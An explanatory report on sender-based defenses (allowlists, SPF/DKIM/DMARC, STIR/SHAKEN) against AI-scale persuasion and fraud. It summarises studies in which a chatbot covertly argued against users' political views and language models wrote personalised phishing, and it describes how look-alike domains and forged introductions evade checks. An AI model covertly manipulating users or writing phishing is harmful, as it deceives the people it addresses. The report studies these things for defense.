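# Allowlists, introductions and authenticated senders as defenses against machine-scale persuasion

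## What does it mean to trust a message by its sender, and why does AI raise the question?

Sender-based trust means deciding whether to accept or believe a message based on who sent it rather than what it says. Most people do this daily, such as when they ignore a call from an unfamiliar number or open a colleague's email without much thought. Email providers, phone companies and online communities do it too, using software that sorts messages by origin before anyone reads them.

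Interest in trusting messages by their sender has grown with the spread of conversational agents, AI systems that carry on a dialogue and adapt what they say to the other person's replies. One operator can use them for machine-scale persuasion, running a great many dialogues at once, each addressed to a particular person and costing very little. Because readers have trouble telling an agent's writing from an honest person's, one response is to rely less on the writing and more on its source. Readers who do this accept messages from known contacts, people those contacts vouch for, and senders whose identity someone has verified.

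### Three questions about one message

Suppose a tenant gets an email from her landlord asking her to pay next month's rent into a new bank account. She needs to know whether the landlord really sent it, whether she has reason to trust him, and whether this particular request is honest. The answers can differ, though people often treat these as one question. The email may come from the landlord's own address, but the landlord may be dishonest. Or the landlord may be honest, but a thief may be writing from his mailbox, which is known as account takeover. An honest landlord with a secure mailbox can still pass on a false claim that he believes. And a stranger whose address nobody can verify may be telling her the truth, for instance by warning her that a thief is using the landlord's mailbox.

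Authentication means checking that a message really comes from the address, domain or number it claims. A bank customer does this by hand when she hangs up on a caller and calls the number printed on her card. Authentication does not show that the sender is honest, because a swindler can register his own domain and prove that his emails come from it.

Several other tools address whether the recipient has reason to trust the sender. An allowlist names the senders whose messages the recipient accepts, and messages from anyone else are blocked, held back or screened. A parent uses one when she sets a child's phone to ring only for family and the school. In an introduction, someone the recipient already trusts says they should accept contact from a stranger, as when a friend texts that her plumber will call this evening. In a web of trust, members vouch for one another, and people or software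 use the chains of vouching to work out whom to trust. A babysitting circle works this way when a family accepts a sitter because friends of their friends have used her.

Webs of trust are typically vulnerable to Sybil identities, which are false identities that one actor uses to pose as many people. For example, a restaurant owner might write forty positive reviews of their own restaurant under forty names. Sybil identities can vouch for each other, so a long list of endorsements proves little unless some come from people the actor does not control.

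None of these tools can establish whether a message is honest. At best, they make honesty more likely, because a dishonest sender risks damaging their own reputation or embarrassing the friend who introduced them.

### From contact to harm

A manipulator has to get through several steps before any harm occurs, and the chance of harm is the product of the chances at each step:

chance of harm = chance of contact × chance that a conversation follows × chance that it persuades

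Each chance is conditional on the step before it. The formula refines a distinction from the study of political persuasion, where a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied that distinction to AI and measured how hard it is to get people to receive a message. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of 8,253 users who saw the paid offer, 73, or fewer than one in a hundred, had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. If such a conversation changes the minds of five people in a hundred, as the researchers assumed from their survey experiments, the advertisement wins over about four of the 8,253. At the same rates, an advertisement that reached 130 million American adults would produce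 about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, so a chance that is negligible for one person can matter a good deal to a sender who reaches millions.

Sender checks mainly affect the first term, the number of contacts. If an allowlist blocks a stranger, it doesn't matter how persuasive the stranger is. A filter that halves the number of contacts also halves the expected harm, provided the other terms stay the same.

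Information about the sender has much less effect once a person is reading the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed people policy messages labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or unlabelled. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions shifted. Chen and colleagues likewise found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI and one that posed as a human.

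These tests varied whether the author was a machine or a human, but not the author's relationship to the reader. A friend may well be more persuasive than a stranger, so the terms of the formula are not quite independent. If a manipulator gets past a sender check, the recipient may be more willing to reply and slower to doubt the message.

### How persuasive the conversation is

The best measurements of the last term come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or human persuader. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about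 something neutral.

AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 percentage points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they had picked the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. After they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, it still led by 4.1 points.

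AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the share given by 6.6 percentage points and AI raised it by 21.3.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in about a minute and a half, while the AI averaged 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasive effect, while their accuracy mattered much less.

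In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is somewhat reassuring for elections but less so for fraud, where the victim has to agree only once.

All of these people had agreed to take part in a paid conversation, so the experiments fixed the first two terms of the formula at one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let the second term vary. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot in one group covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group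 used an ordinary version for those eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

On a yes-or-no measure, eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved support for basic income by about 1 percentage point, while one open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though a finer scale showed a small effect. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in its group never encountered the topic. Those who did got a brief aside, typically 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose conversations offered more openings to raise the topic were no more persuaded.

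Participants had signed up for the covert chatbot and used it every week, so an allowlist would have let it through. Its influence was limited by the shortage of conversations on the right subject. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, also stresses this limit in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), noting that chatbots persuade only people who engage with them. Sender checks are therefore one limit among several, and probably not the strongest one in politics, because most people would rather talk about something else.

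The last term has been rising. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than the advertisements.

### Fraud needs less conversation

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to make people click a harmful link or give up a password. A single click can do the damage, without any conversation. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For 3,310 of them, software searched the web for the person's email address. Freely available language models then turned the results into a profile,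 and the profile into a tailored email from a plausible stranger, such as a conference organiser.

Ten per cent of these recipients clicked, compared with 3.7 per cent for a generic email written by an AI and 4.1 per cent for one written by a human. Emails that a senior researcher personalised by hand reached 24.2 per cent, but each of the 100 took seven minutes, while the automated ones cost about three cents each. The staff knew that an exercise was coming and the models were modest, so a real attacker might do better. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 per cent clicked on fully automated personalised emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for control emails. That experiment had only 101 participants, and the gap between its 54 per cent and the German study's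 10 per cent suggests that click rates depend heavily on the setting.

The German university had put the sending server on its spam filter's allowlist, so the emails were almost certain to reach their recipients. When the researchers ran the emails through the university's filters, the filters flagged 1 of 3,949. The researchers noted that the sender names, which the campaign reused, would have been a reliable signal.

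Attackers can also fake the signals that people look for in a sender. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails that drew on details of their own jobs. Emails in which a named person mentioned a real coworker, in effect forging an introduction, scored higher than emails from a department. The evidence is tentative because participants knew the emails were fake and the researchers made this comparison only after the fact.

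### Why fluent text draws attention to the sender

Good writing used to reveal something about the writer because it took effort. A letter that answered a job advertisement point by point showed that the applicant had read the advertisement and cared enough to spend an hour replying. Economists call this a costly signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) argue that language models undermine it by making the effort unnecessary.

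*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that employers relied less on cover letters and more on workers' records after an AI writing tool was introduced. In April 2023 the labour platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that writes a tailored cover letter at one click, and employers could not see who had used it. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52 per cent. The correlation between being contacted and the worker's reputation score, which summarises past work on the platform, rose by 22 per cent. Employers were judging competence rather than honesty, but a wary reader of email might make the same shift from the text to the sender's record. Cui and colleagues note that the change may favour established workers over newcomers.

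Readers are unlikely to recover the old signal by learning to spot AI prose. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell AI content from human content, and found accuracy generally close to chance. Text was hardest, with only 2 of 24 results clearly better than chance, compared with all 3 for voice. Failing to spot a machine is different from failing to spot a lie, since many honest people now write with AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05.

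Software may judge content better than people do. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 emails to the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sorted them into phishing and legitimate mail with 97.25 per cent accuracy and no false alarms. The test was small, and the German filters let nearly everything through, but the result is a reason not to dismiss content screening. A persuasive conversation about a policy or a charity is harder to screen than a phishing email, because it may contain no harmful link or false statement.

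### Persuasion that people want

Much persuasion is honest, and people are often glad of it afterwards. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The AI that outdid the canvassers was raising money for children, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, capable persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of experiments, reports that people were more open to the opposing side of an argument when they thought an AI rather than another person had written the message.

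A sender check cannot separate honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. If it blocks strangers, it also blocks honest ones, which reduces reachability, or how easily a legitimate sender can get a message to someone who would want it. This most harms newcomers, legitimate senders with no contacts, record or sponsor in the system, such as a charity making its first appeal.

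## How does email authentication work, and what has it stopped?

The engineers who designed email in the early 1980s included almost no way to check who had sent a message. Anyone running a mail server could write any address in the From line, just as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Security researchers call this spoofing. Three later standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a receiver check whether a message comes from the domain in its From address, which is the part after the @ sign.

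### One message from sender to inbox

Suppose a bank that owns the domain bank.example emails a customer to say that her statement is ready. The message carries two sender addresses. Mail servers return undeliverable mail to the envelope address, while the customer's mail program shows her the From address. The two can differ for innocent reasons, such as when the bank pays a mailing company to send its statements.

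SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the server that sent the message. The bank uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory in which computers look up domains, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. When the message arrives, the customer's mail provider looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the sending server is on it. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues explain in *From Matrix to Metrics* that this verifies only the envelope domain. A fraudster can use his own domain in the envelope address, pass SPF, and still show the bank's address in the From line.

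With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server digitally signs each outgoing message with a private key, and the bank publishes the matching public key in DNS. The receiver can use the public key to confirm that the key's owner signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts, which include the body and the From line. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the domain in the From line. And a receiver who finds no signature cannot tell whether the sender is a fraudster or doesn't use DKIM.

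DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the address that the customer sees:

pass DMARC = (SPF passes and its domain matches the From domain) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches the From domain)

Under the usual, relaxed setting, a subdomain such as mail.bank.example counts as a match for bank.example. The bank also publishes a policy for messages that fail. It can ask receivers to take no action ("none"), treat the messages as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). The bank can also request reports of failures, which help it learn that someone is forging its address or that its own mailing company has set something up wrongly.

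SPF, DKIM and DMARC authenticate the domain a message comes from, not the person who sent it. Anyone who opens a Gmail account can send mail that passes as gmail.com, whatever name they gave when they signed up. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF records, contrasts the three standards with OpenPGP and S/MIME, which can authenticate a message end to end between correspondents.

### A forgery, a look-alike and a mailing list

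A fraudster who wants a bank customer's password might email her as support@bank.example from his own server. If he puts the bank's domain on the envelope, SPF fails because his server is not on the bank's list. If he uses his own domain, SPF passes, but that domain does not match the From line. A valid DKIM signature from his own domain would not match it either, so the message fails DMARC in both cases. If the bank's DMARC policy is "reject", the customer should never see the message, but if it is "none", the message may land in her inbox like any other.

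He might instead register bank-alerts.example, which takes a few minutes. He can then publish an SPF list naming his server, set up a DKIM key and adopt a strict DMARC policy. His email correctly passes every check, because it does come from bank-alerts.example. The checks don't establish whether that domain is connected to the customer's bank. The From line can also include a display name, such as "Bank Customer Service", which none of the three standards verifies.

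The last case involves no fraud. A lecturer writes to a gardening club's mailing list from her address at university.example, whose DMARC policy is "reject". The club's server adds the club's name to the subject line and a footer at the bottom, then sends a copy to each member. SPF passes only for the club's domain, which does not match the lecturer's From address. The additions also break the university's DKIM signature, so the message fails DMARC. If the server had passed the message on unchanged, the signature would have remained valid and the message would have passed. Google does not require the domains to match for mailing-list messages, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, but it generally applies the sending domain's policy when a message fails. Like all strict sender checks, DMARC therefore blocks some legitimate mail.

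### Publishing a record and enforcing it

DMARC protects a domain only if its owner publishes a record and sets a policy that asks receivers to act. Länge and colleagues scanned the records of the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. Their study differs from most in taking account of settings that can weaken a policy without the owner noticing. An owner might tell receivers to reject forgeries of bank.example but to take no action on forgeries of its subdomains, for example, and a fraudster could then write from an invented address at support.bank.example. On 1 April 2025 the domains divided as follows:

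| What the domain's DMARC record asked receivers to do | Domains out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| No record found | 44,414 |
| Record invalid because of errors | 625 |
| Take no action, on the main domain or its subdomains | 28,133 |
| Act on only some forged messages | 983 |
| At least treat all forged messages as spam | 11,163 |
| Reject all forged messages | 14,682 |

More than half of these domains had a DMARC record, but only about a quarter of all the domains had a policy requesting action on every forged message. Among the valid records, 51.2 per cent gave recipients no protection. By December, the share of domains with a record had risen from 55.6 to 58.4 per cent, and the share with the setup that the researchers recommend, which rejects all forgeries and requests reports, from 13.1 to 14.8 per cent. Nine in ten domains did not change their configuration in eight months.

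Companies that sell DMARC services find a similar gap. EasyDMARC (2026) scanned 1.8 million domains and found valid DMARC records on 52.1 per cent and enforcement on 22.9 per cent. Among Fortune 500 companies, more than 80 per cent enforced. Valimail (2026) reports higher figures, with DMARC on 78 per cent of domains and enforcement on 42 per cent, which shows how much the results depend on which domains a company counts and how it defines enforcement.

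One reason for the gap is that organisations are wary of blocking their own mail. A large organisation may send mail through a payroll firm, a ticketing system and several marketing agencies, and may not have a complete list of them. If it switches to "reject" before they all authenticate properly, receivers will block some of its legitimate mail. Länge and colleagues therefore recommend starting with "none" and reading the reports, then moving to "reject". Many domains follow this path, but over the eight months, 185 adopted a quarantine policy with reports and then dropped DMARC altogether, probably because receivers had been treating too many legitimate messages as forgeries.

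The owners of 15.5 per cent of valid records neither ask receivers to act nor request reports. Caution does not explain this, because these owners get no protection and learn nothing that would help them move to a stricter policy. The only benefit the researchers could find is that having a record satisfies the large mail providers.

Legal requirements have done more to increase adoption. *The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication* (2021) found DMARC on only about 11 per cent of domains overall, but on a high share of American and British government domains, where binding directives required it.

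In May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's standards body, replaced the DMARC specification. Domain owners can now set a policy for subdomains that do not exist, such as support.bank.example, according to dmarc.org's *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The new version also drops the option to apply a policy to only a percentage of messages. Look-alike domains still pass. Länge and colleagues, writing while the new version was a draft, expected it to have little effect in the near future because owners had been slow to adopt the old one. A successor to DKIM, called DKIM2, is still in draft, according to the vendor Red Sift.

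### What the large mail providers require

Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have required everyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders, meaning those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to such accounts, must meet further conditions:

- They must set up both SPF and DKIM, and at least one must match the From domain.
- They must publish a DMARC record, though a policy of "none" is enough.
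- They must keep the rate at which recipients report their mail as spam below 0.3 per cent.
- They must let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click.

A sender who reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. In November 2025 Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections.

Yahoo introduced matching authentication rules in February 2024, but one of its managers told the email company Mailgun that anyone who regularly sends mass mail should consider themselves a bulk sender, regardless of volume. Microsoft followed in May 2025 for Outlook.com, Hotmail.com and Live.com. It also accepts "none" but recommends "reject".

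The rules had a large effect on the mail they target. Google reported a 65 per cent fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, which cites Forbes. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that an earlier, simpler requirement, that mail to Gmail carry some form of authentication, had already cut unauthenticated messages by 75 per cent. Microsoft's rule had a less visible effect. Länge and colleagues began their scans a month before it arrived and saw DMARC records rise steadily, with no jump.

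These falls do not measure fraud, because the number of unauthenticated messages drops when any sender turns on DKIM, whether it is an honest shop or a swindler. Neither change makes anyone safer from swindlers. Because providers accept a DMARC policy of "none", a bulk sender can also comply in full while leaving its own domain open to forgery.

### How much malicious mail passes

The security company Darktrace detected more than 32 million phishing emails among its customers in 2025, and 70 per cent of them passed DMARC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. Between December 2023 and July 2024, 62 per cent of the 17.8 million it detected passed, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024).

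*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024), an academic study, reports a much lower share for January 2020. Its data come from thousands of organisations that used Microsoft's email service and the security company Barracuda. Of the phishing emails that reached their accounts that month, 10.4 per cent passed DMARC, compared with 30.0 per cent of clean emails. Barracuda and the company that reported the 70 per cent figure have different customers and detect phishing in different ways, so the difference between 10 and 70 per cent does not cleanly measure change. But far fewer domains had DMARC records in 2020, and emails from honest senders often failed too.

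A high DMARC pass rate among phishing emails shows that passing is little evidence that a message is safe, but it is not evidence that DMARC has failed. If receivers reject forged messages, most of the phishing emails left for a company like Darktrace to detect will be ones that pass. The share that passes would rise even if the total amount of phishing fell.

A rough calculation suggests that failing DMARC is a useful warning sign, but passing it offers little reassurance. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), using data from the internet company Cloudflare, reports that 89 per cent of all email passed DMARC and 11 per cent was malicious. If 100 of every 1,000 emails are phishing, and 90 per cent of the honest emails and 70 per cent of the phishing ones pass, then 810 honest emails and 70 phishing emails pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that an email is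 phishing only from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. Of the 120 emails that fail, 30 are phishing, or 25 per cent. The rates come from different networks, so the result is only an illustration.

Phishing emails pass authentication mostly because phishers don't need to forge anyone's domain. In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found that only 10 per cent of the emails in PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, forged the sender's address. The rest came from accounts or domains that the attackers controlled, and made their false claims in the display name or the text. Attackers don't need their own servers either. Luo and colleagues traced more than a third of the phishing emails they studied to highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, which mostly carry legitimate mail.

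### Losses from business email compromise

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an employee, supplier or other trusted party and asks someone in an organisation to send money or confidential information. The landlord's email about a new bank account would be an example if it were sent to a company's accounts department. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, ranks this crime second by losses, after investment fraud. Victims reported losing almost $3.05 billion to it in 2025, according to CyberScoop.

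That total doesn't show how well DMARC works, because the FBI counts losses by type of crime, not by how the fraudster sent the message. The vendor dmarcian notes that such emails can come from compromised mailboxes as well as forged domains, and DMARC cannot stop a message sent from the real account. Some of the forged domains will have had no enforced policy, so those losses reflect a failure to use DMARC properly. The total also leaves out victims who never complained, and nobody knows how much higher it would have been without authentication.

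Evidence about methods suggests that forging an exact domain is a modest part of the problem. Cloudflare (2026) counted about $123 million in attempted thefts in the emails it analysed for 2025, the vast majority of it involving impersonation of a person's name. A fraudster can use someone's name without forging their domain. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, lists the companies through which these fraudsters register their own domains, with NameCheap first at 16 per cent.

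The same report describes a gang called Scripted Sparrow. Attacks seeking wire transfers rose 88 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the gang drove much of that rise. Its members send fake invoices for executive coaching with an invented exchange between the coaching firm and one of the target company's executives, so that someone senior appears to have approved the invoice. The exchange works like a forged introduction, and authenticating the outer message does not verify it.

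AI's share of these losses is hard to establish. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI attributed just over $30 million of the 2025 losses from business email compromise, about 1 per cent, to AI-written emails and cloned voices. The bureau warned that its figures for AI may be too low, and victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it.

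### What a verified domain makes possible

Authentication has made it harder to forge the exact domain of an organisation that enforces DMARC, provided the receiver applies the policy, which some do not. Cloudflare describes companies that route incoming mail through an outside filtering service before it reaches Microsoft's servers. If those servers do not check the original sender again, they may treat a forged message as internal mail because it came from a trusted machine.

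A persuader who uses his own name doesn't need to exploit such gaps. Suppose a campaign group registers a domain, sets up all three standards, and has a conversational agent write to a million voters and answer their replies. Its messages pass because the group is truthful about where they come from, and the checks don't cover whether anything else in them is true.

The best argument for authentication is that it makes other defences possible. If anyone could write as bank.example, complaints about forged mail would count against the bank, and blocking the domain would stop the bank's own mail from reaching its customers while the fraudster moved on to another name. Once receivers can verify the domain, they can keep a record of how its owner behaves. Google tracks sending volume and complaints for each domain, and frequent spam reports make a domain's later messages more likely to go to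 the spam folder. Messages from an address in the recipient's contacts are less likely to go there, which fraudsters could easily exploit if anyone could forge the address.

Google also tells new senders to start with small volumes and increase them slowly, because it may limit their mail if volume jumps suddenly. This slows an operator who wants to reach millions of people quickly from a new domain, but it also slows honest newcomers.

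Software can also compare a verified domain with the sender's claims. Liu and colleagues' detector works out who an email claims to be from, looks up that organisation's real domains, and raises an alarm if the sending domain is not among them and the email asks the reader to do something. It caught 86.4 per cent of 14,672 phishing emails that language models had written for particular people, and wrongly flagged 0.81 per cent of legitimate emails. It would catch an email from bank-alerts.example if the email claimed to come from the bank and the bank was in its database. It relies on DMARC to deal with exact forgeries, and is not designed to catch senders who make no false claim about who they are.

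Reputation also has limits, because a fraudster can abandon a domain once complaints build up and register another. About 1.6 million of the phishing emails that Darktrace detected in 2025, or 5 per cent, came from newly created domains. Luo and colleagues found that the networks sending mostly phishing also changed from month to month, so fixed blocklists went out of date. The reputable networks that sent a lot of phishing carried too much honest mail to block. When the researchers instead used continually updated records of each network's behaviour, they found 3 to 5 per cent more attacks than Barracuda's existing detectors had caught.

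Complaints are also a poor measure of deception. At Google's limit of 0.3 per cent, a sender of 5,000 messages a day must stay below 15 complaints. Crude spam can easily draw that many, but a polite and interesting correspondent may not, even if much of what it writes is false. Recipients cannot report deception they have not noticed, and participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at noticing it. A persuasive agent could therefore mislead many people and keep its domain in good standing.

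## How does caller ID authentication work, and has it reduced unwanted calls?

Telephone fraudsters can forge a caller's number much as email fraudsters forge a From address. For most of the history of caller ID, the caller's phone company passed along whatever number the caller's equipment supplied, and the other companies carrying the call had no good way to check it. Some false numbers are innocent, as when a bank employee's call shows the bank's main customer line, but a fraudster can show that number too.

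Phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to digitally sign calls and vouch for the caller's number. In 2019 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, to require it on internet-based phone networks by 30 June 2021, though some smaller companies got more time. More than 1,900 companies took part in 2025, according to the *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) from STI-GA, the industry body that decides who may sign.

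### One call from a bank to its customer

When a bank calls a customer, the bank's phone company sends a set-up message across the network that includes the number to display. Before sending it, the company assigns the call an attestation level of A, B or C, based on how much it knows about the bank and the bank's right to use that number. The company puts the number, the attestation level and its own name into a short record and signs the record with its private key. It then attaches the record to the set-up message, along with the location of the matching public key.

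The call may cross several other companies' networks before it reaches the customer's phone company, which fetches the public key and checks the signature, as a mail provider does with DKIM. That company then decides whether to put the call through, label it as likely spam or block it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, explains that companies feed the attestation level into software that also looks for suspicious calling patterns.

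| Level | What the signing company asserts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | A bank calls from a number that its own phone company assigned |
| B | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | A clinic gets its number from one company and calls through another |
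| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | A company passes on a call from abroad |

A company that gives a call an A claims to know that the number is not forged. It gives a B or C when it cannot be sure, and many of those calls are legitimate.

In email authentication, the owner of bank.example vouches for its own domain, but the holder of a phone number usually publishes no key. Any company with permission to sign can sign a call that shows any number, and the receiving company has to trust that the signer checked. The signature proves which company signed the call, but the reliability of the grade depends on that company's honesty and care.

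### Where signatures disappear

The record travels inside the message that internet-based phone networks use to set up a call. Older networks use a different technology that cannot carry it. If a call between two modern phone companies crosses any older network on the way, the signature is lost and the receiving company sees an unsigned call.

American law exempts the older parts of a network from the signing requirement. The remaining hardship exemptions matter much less. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) found 105 filings, about 1 per cent of the total, from companies that said they could not get permission to sign.

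Large phone companies have mostly modernised their connections with one another, but smaller ones often have not. The call-analytics company TNS found that 85 per cent of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 per cent between smaller ones. Telecompetitor's *Top tier carriers strengthening robocall mitigation with signed traffic success*, an account of an earlier TNS report, describes how robocallers, who place automated calls in bulk, hide their traffic by sending it through companies that still use old circuits.

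The share of calls that arrive with a signature has risen a good deal in the past year. TransNexus, which sells software for signing and screening calls, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. In its sample, the share rose from an 18-month low of 38.0 per cent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) to 44.9 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) and 54.3 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). The August figure, 54.8 per cent, was the highest the company had recorded.

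Unsigned calls are therefore still too common to be suspicious in themselves. In July, 45.7% of calls in the sample arrived unsigned, but only 3.5% of all calls were robocalls. Even if every robocall had been unsigned, more than nine in ten unsigned calls would have been something else. A phone company that blocked every unsigned call would cut off many ordinary callers.

### What an A is worth on average

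In the same July figures, a call with an A-level grade was less likely to be a robocall, but the grade did not rule one out. Robocalls made up 3.5 per cent of all calls, 1.7 per cent of A-level calls, 5.2 per cent of B-level and 8.7 per cent of C-level. These are a vendor's figures from its own customers, and a robocall is not necessarily illegal or unwelcome, since pharmacies and schools make automated calls too.

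It helps to turn the percentages into odds, meaning the number of robocalls for each call of any other kind:

odds for any call = 3.5 ÷ 96.5 ≈ 0.036

odds for an A-level call = 1.7 ÷ 98.3 ≈ 0.017

An A-level call is therefore about half as likely as the average call to be a robocall, while a B-level call is about 1.5 times as likely and a C-level call about 2.6 times. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives robocall rates of 3.2 per cent for all calls and 1.6 per cent for A-level calls, so the A-level rate was again about half the average the following month.

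The benefit is modest. Phone companies give more A grades than B and C grades combined, so more than a third of the graded robocalls in July still received an A.

### Why the average misleads for a careless signer

An A is informative only to the extent that signers give it to robocalls less often than to other calls:

odds after an A = odds before × (share of robocalls that get an A ÷ share of other calls that get an A)

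In the July sample, about 16 per cent of robocalls and 34 per cent of other calls got an A, so an A cut the odds that a call was a robocall by slightly more than half. But these shares combine careful and careless companies. If a company gives everyone an A, its As don't change the odds.

Suppose a phone company signs every call with an A, and 400 of every 1,000 calls are robocalls. Applying the average halving would put the chance that one of its A-level calls is a robocall at about 24 per cent. The true figure is 40 per cent, the same as it would be with no grade.

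Some companies come close to this. TransNexus ranks signers by the proportion of their signed calls that are robocalls, and in July the ten with the highest proportions gave 98.6 per cent of their signed calls an A. The figure varies from month to month. It was 89.4 per cent in September 2025, 87.7 per cent in January 2026 and 71 per cent in August, when these companies gave 27 per cent of their calls a C. Even 71 per cent is far above the one-third of all calls that got an A.

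A call's signature reliably identifies the signer even when the grade is worthless, so the receiving company can track how each signer's calls turn out and give less weight to A grades from signers with bad records, as TransNexus recommends. Mail providers do much the same when they track complaints against a verified domain.

### The New Hampshire calls

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received calls in which what sounded like President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid someone $150 to make the recording with AI. Caller ID showed the number of a prominent New Hampshire political operative who had no connection with Kramer, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025).

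Lingo Telecom put the calls onto the network and signed 3,978 of them with an A, telling every company further along that its customer had a verified right to the number. But Lingo had relied on the customer's own assurance, and the number belonged to someone else.

On 6 February, about two weeks after the calls, the FCC warned Lingo in a letter that other companies might have to stop accepting its traffic. In May the FCC proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo. Lingo settled in August for $1 million. The FCC confirmed Kramer's fine in September and referred it to the Justice Department in December, as it does with unpaid fines.

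The voters faced a forged voice and a forged number, and the A supported only the number. STIR/SHAKEN does not verify whose voice is on the line. A correct grade might not have stopped the calls either. Lingo should have given them a B, because it knew its customer but not whether the customer had a right to the number. Most of the calls would probably still have gone through, since many legitimate calls carry a B. The A made things worse because screening software could treat it as evidence that the forged number was genuine.

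### How undeserved As come about

Lingo's mistake is common. In comments to the FCC, the American Bankers Association and other groups described 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or B attestation. Numeracle, a company that sells caller verification, told the FCC that 48 per cent of illegal calls had an A.

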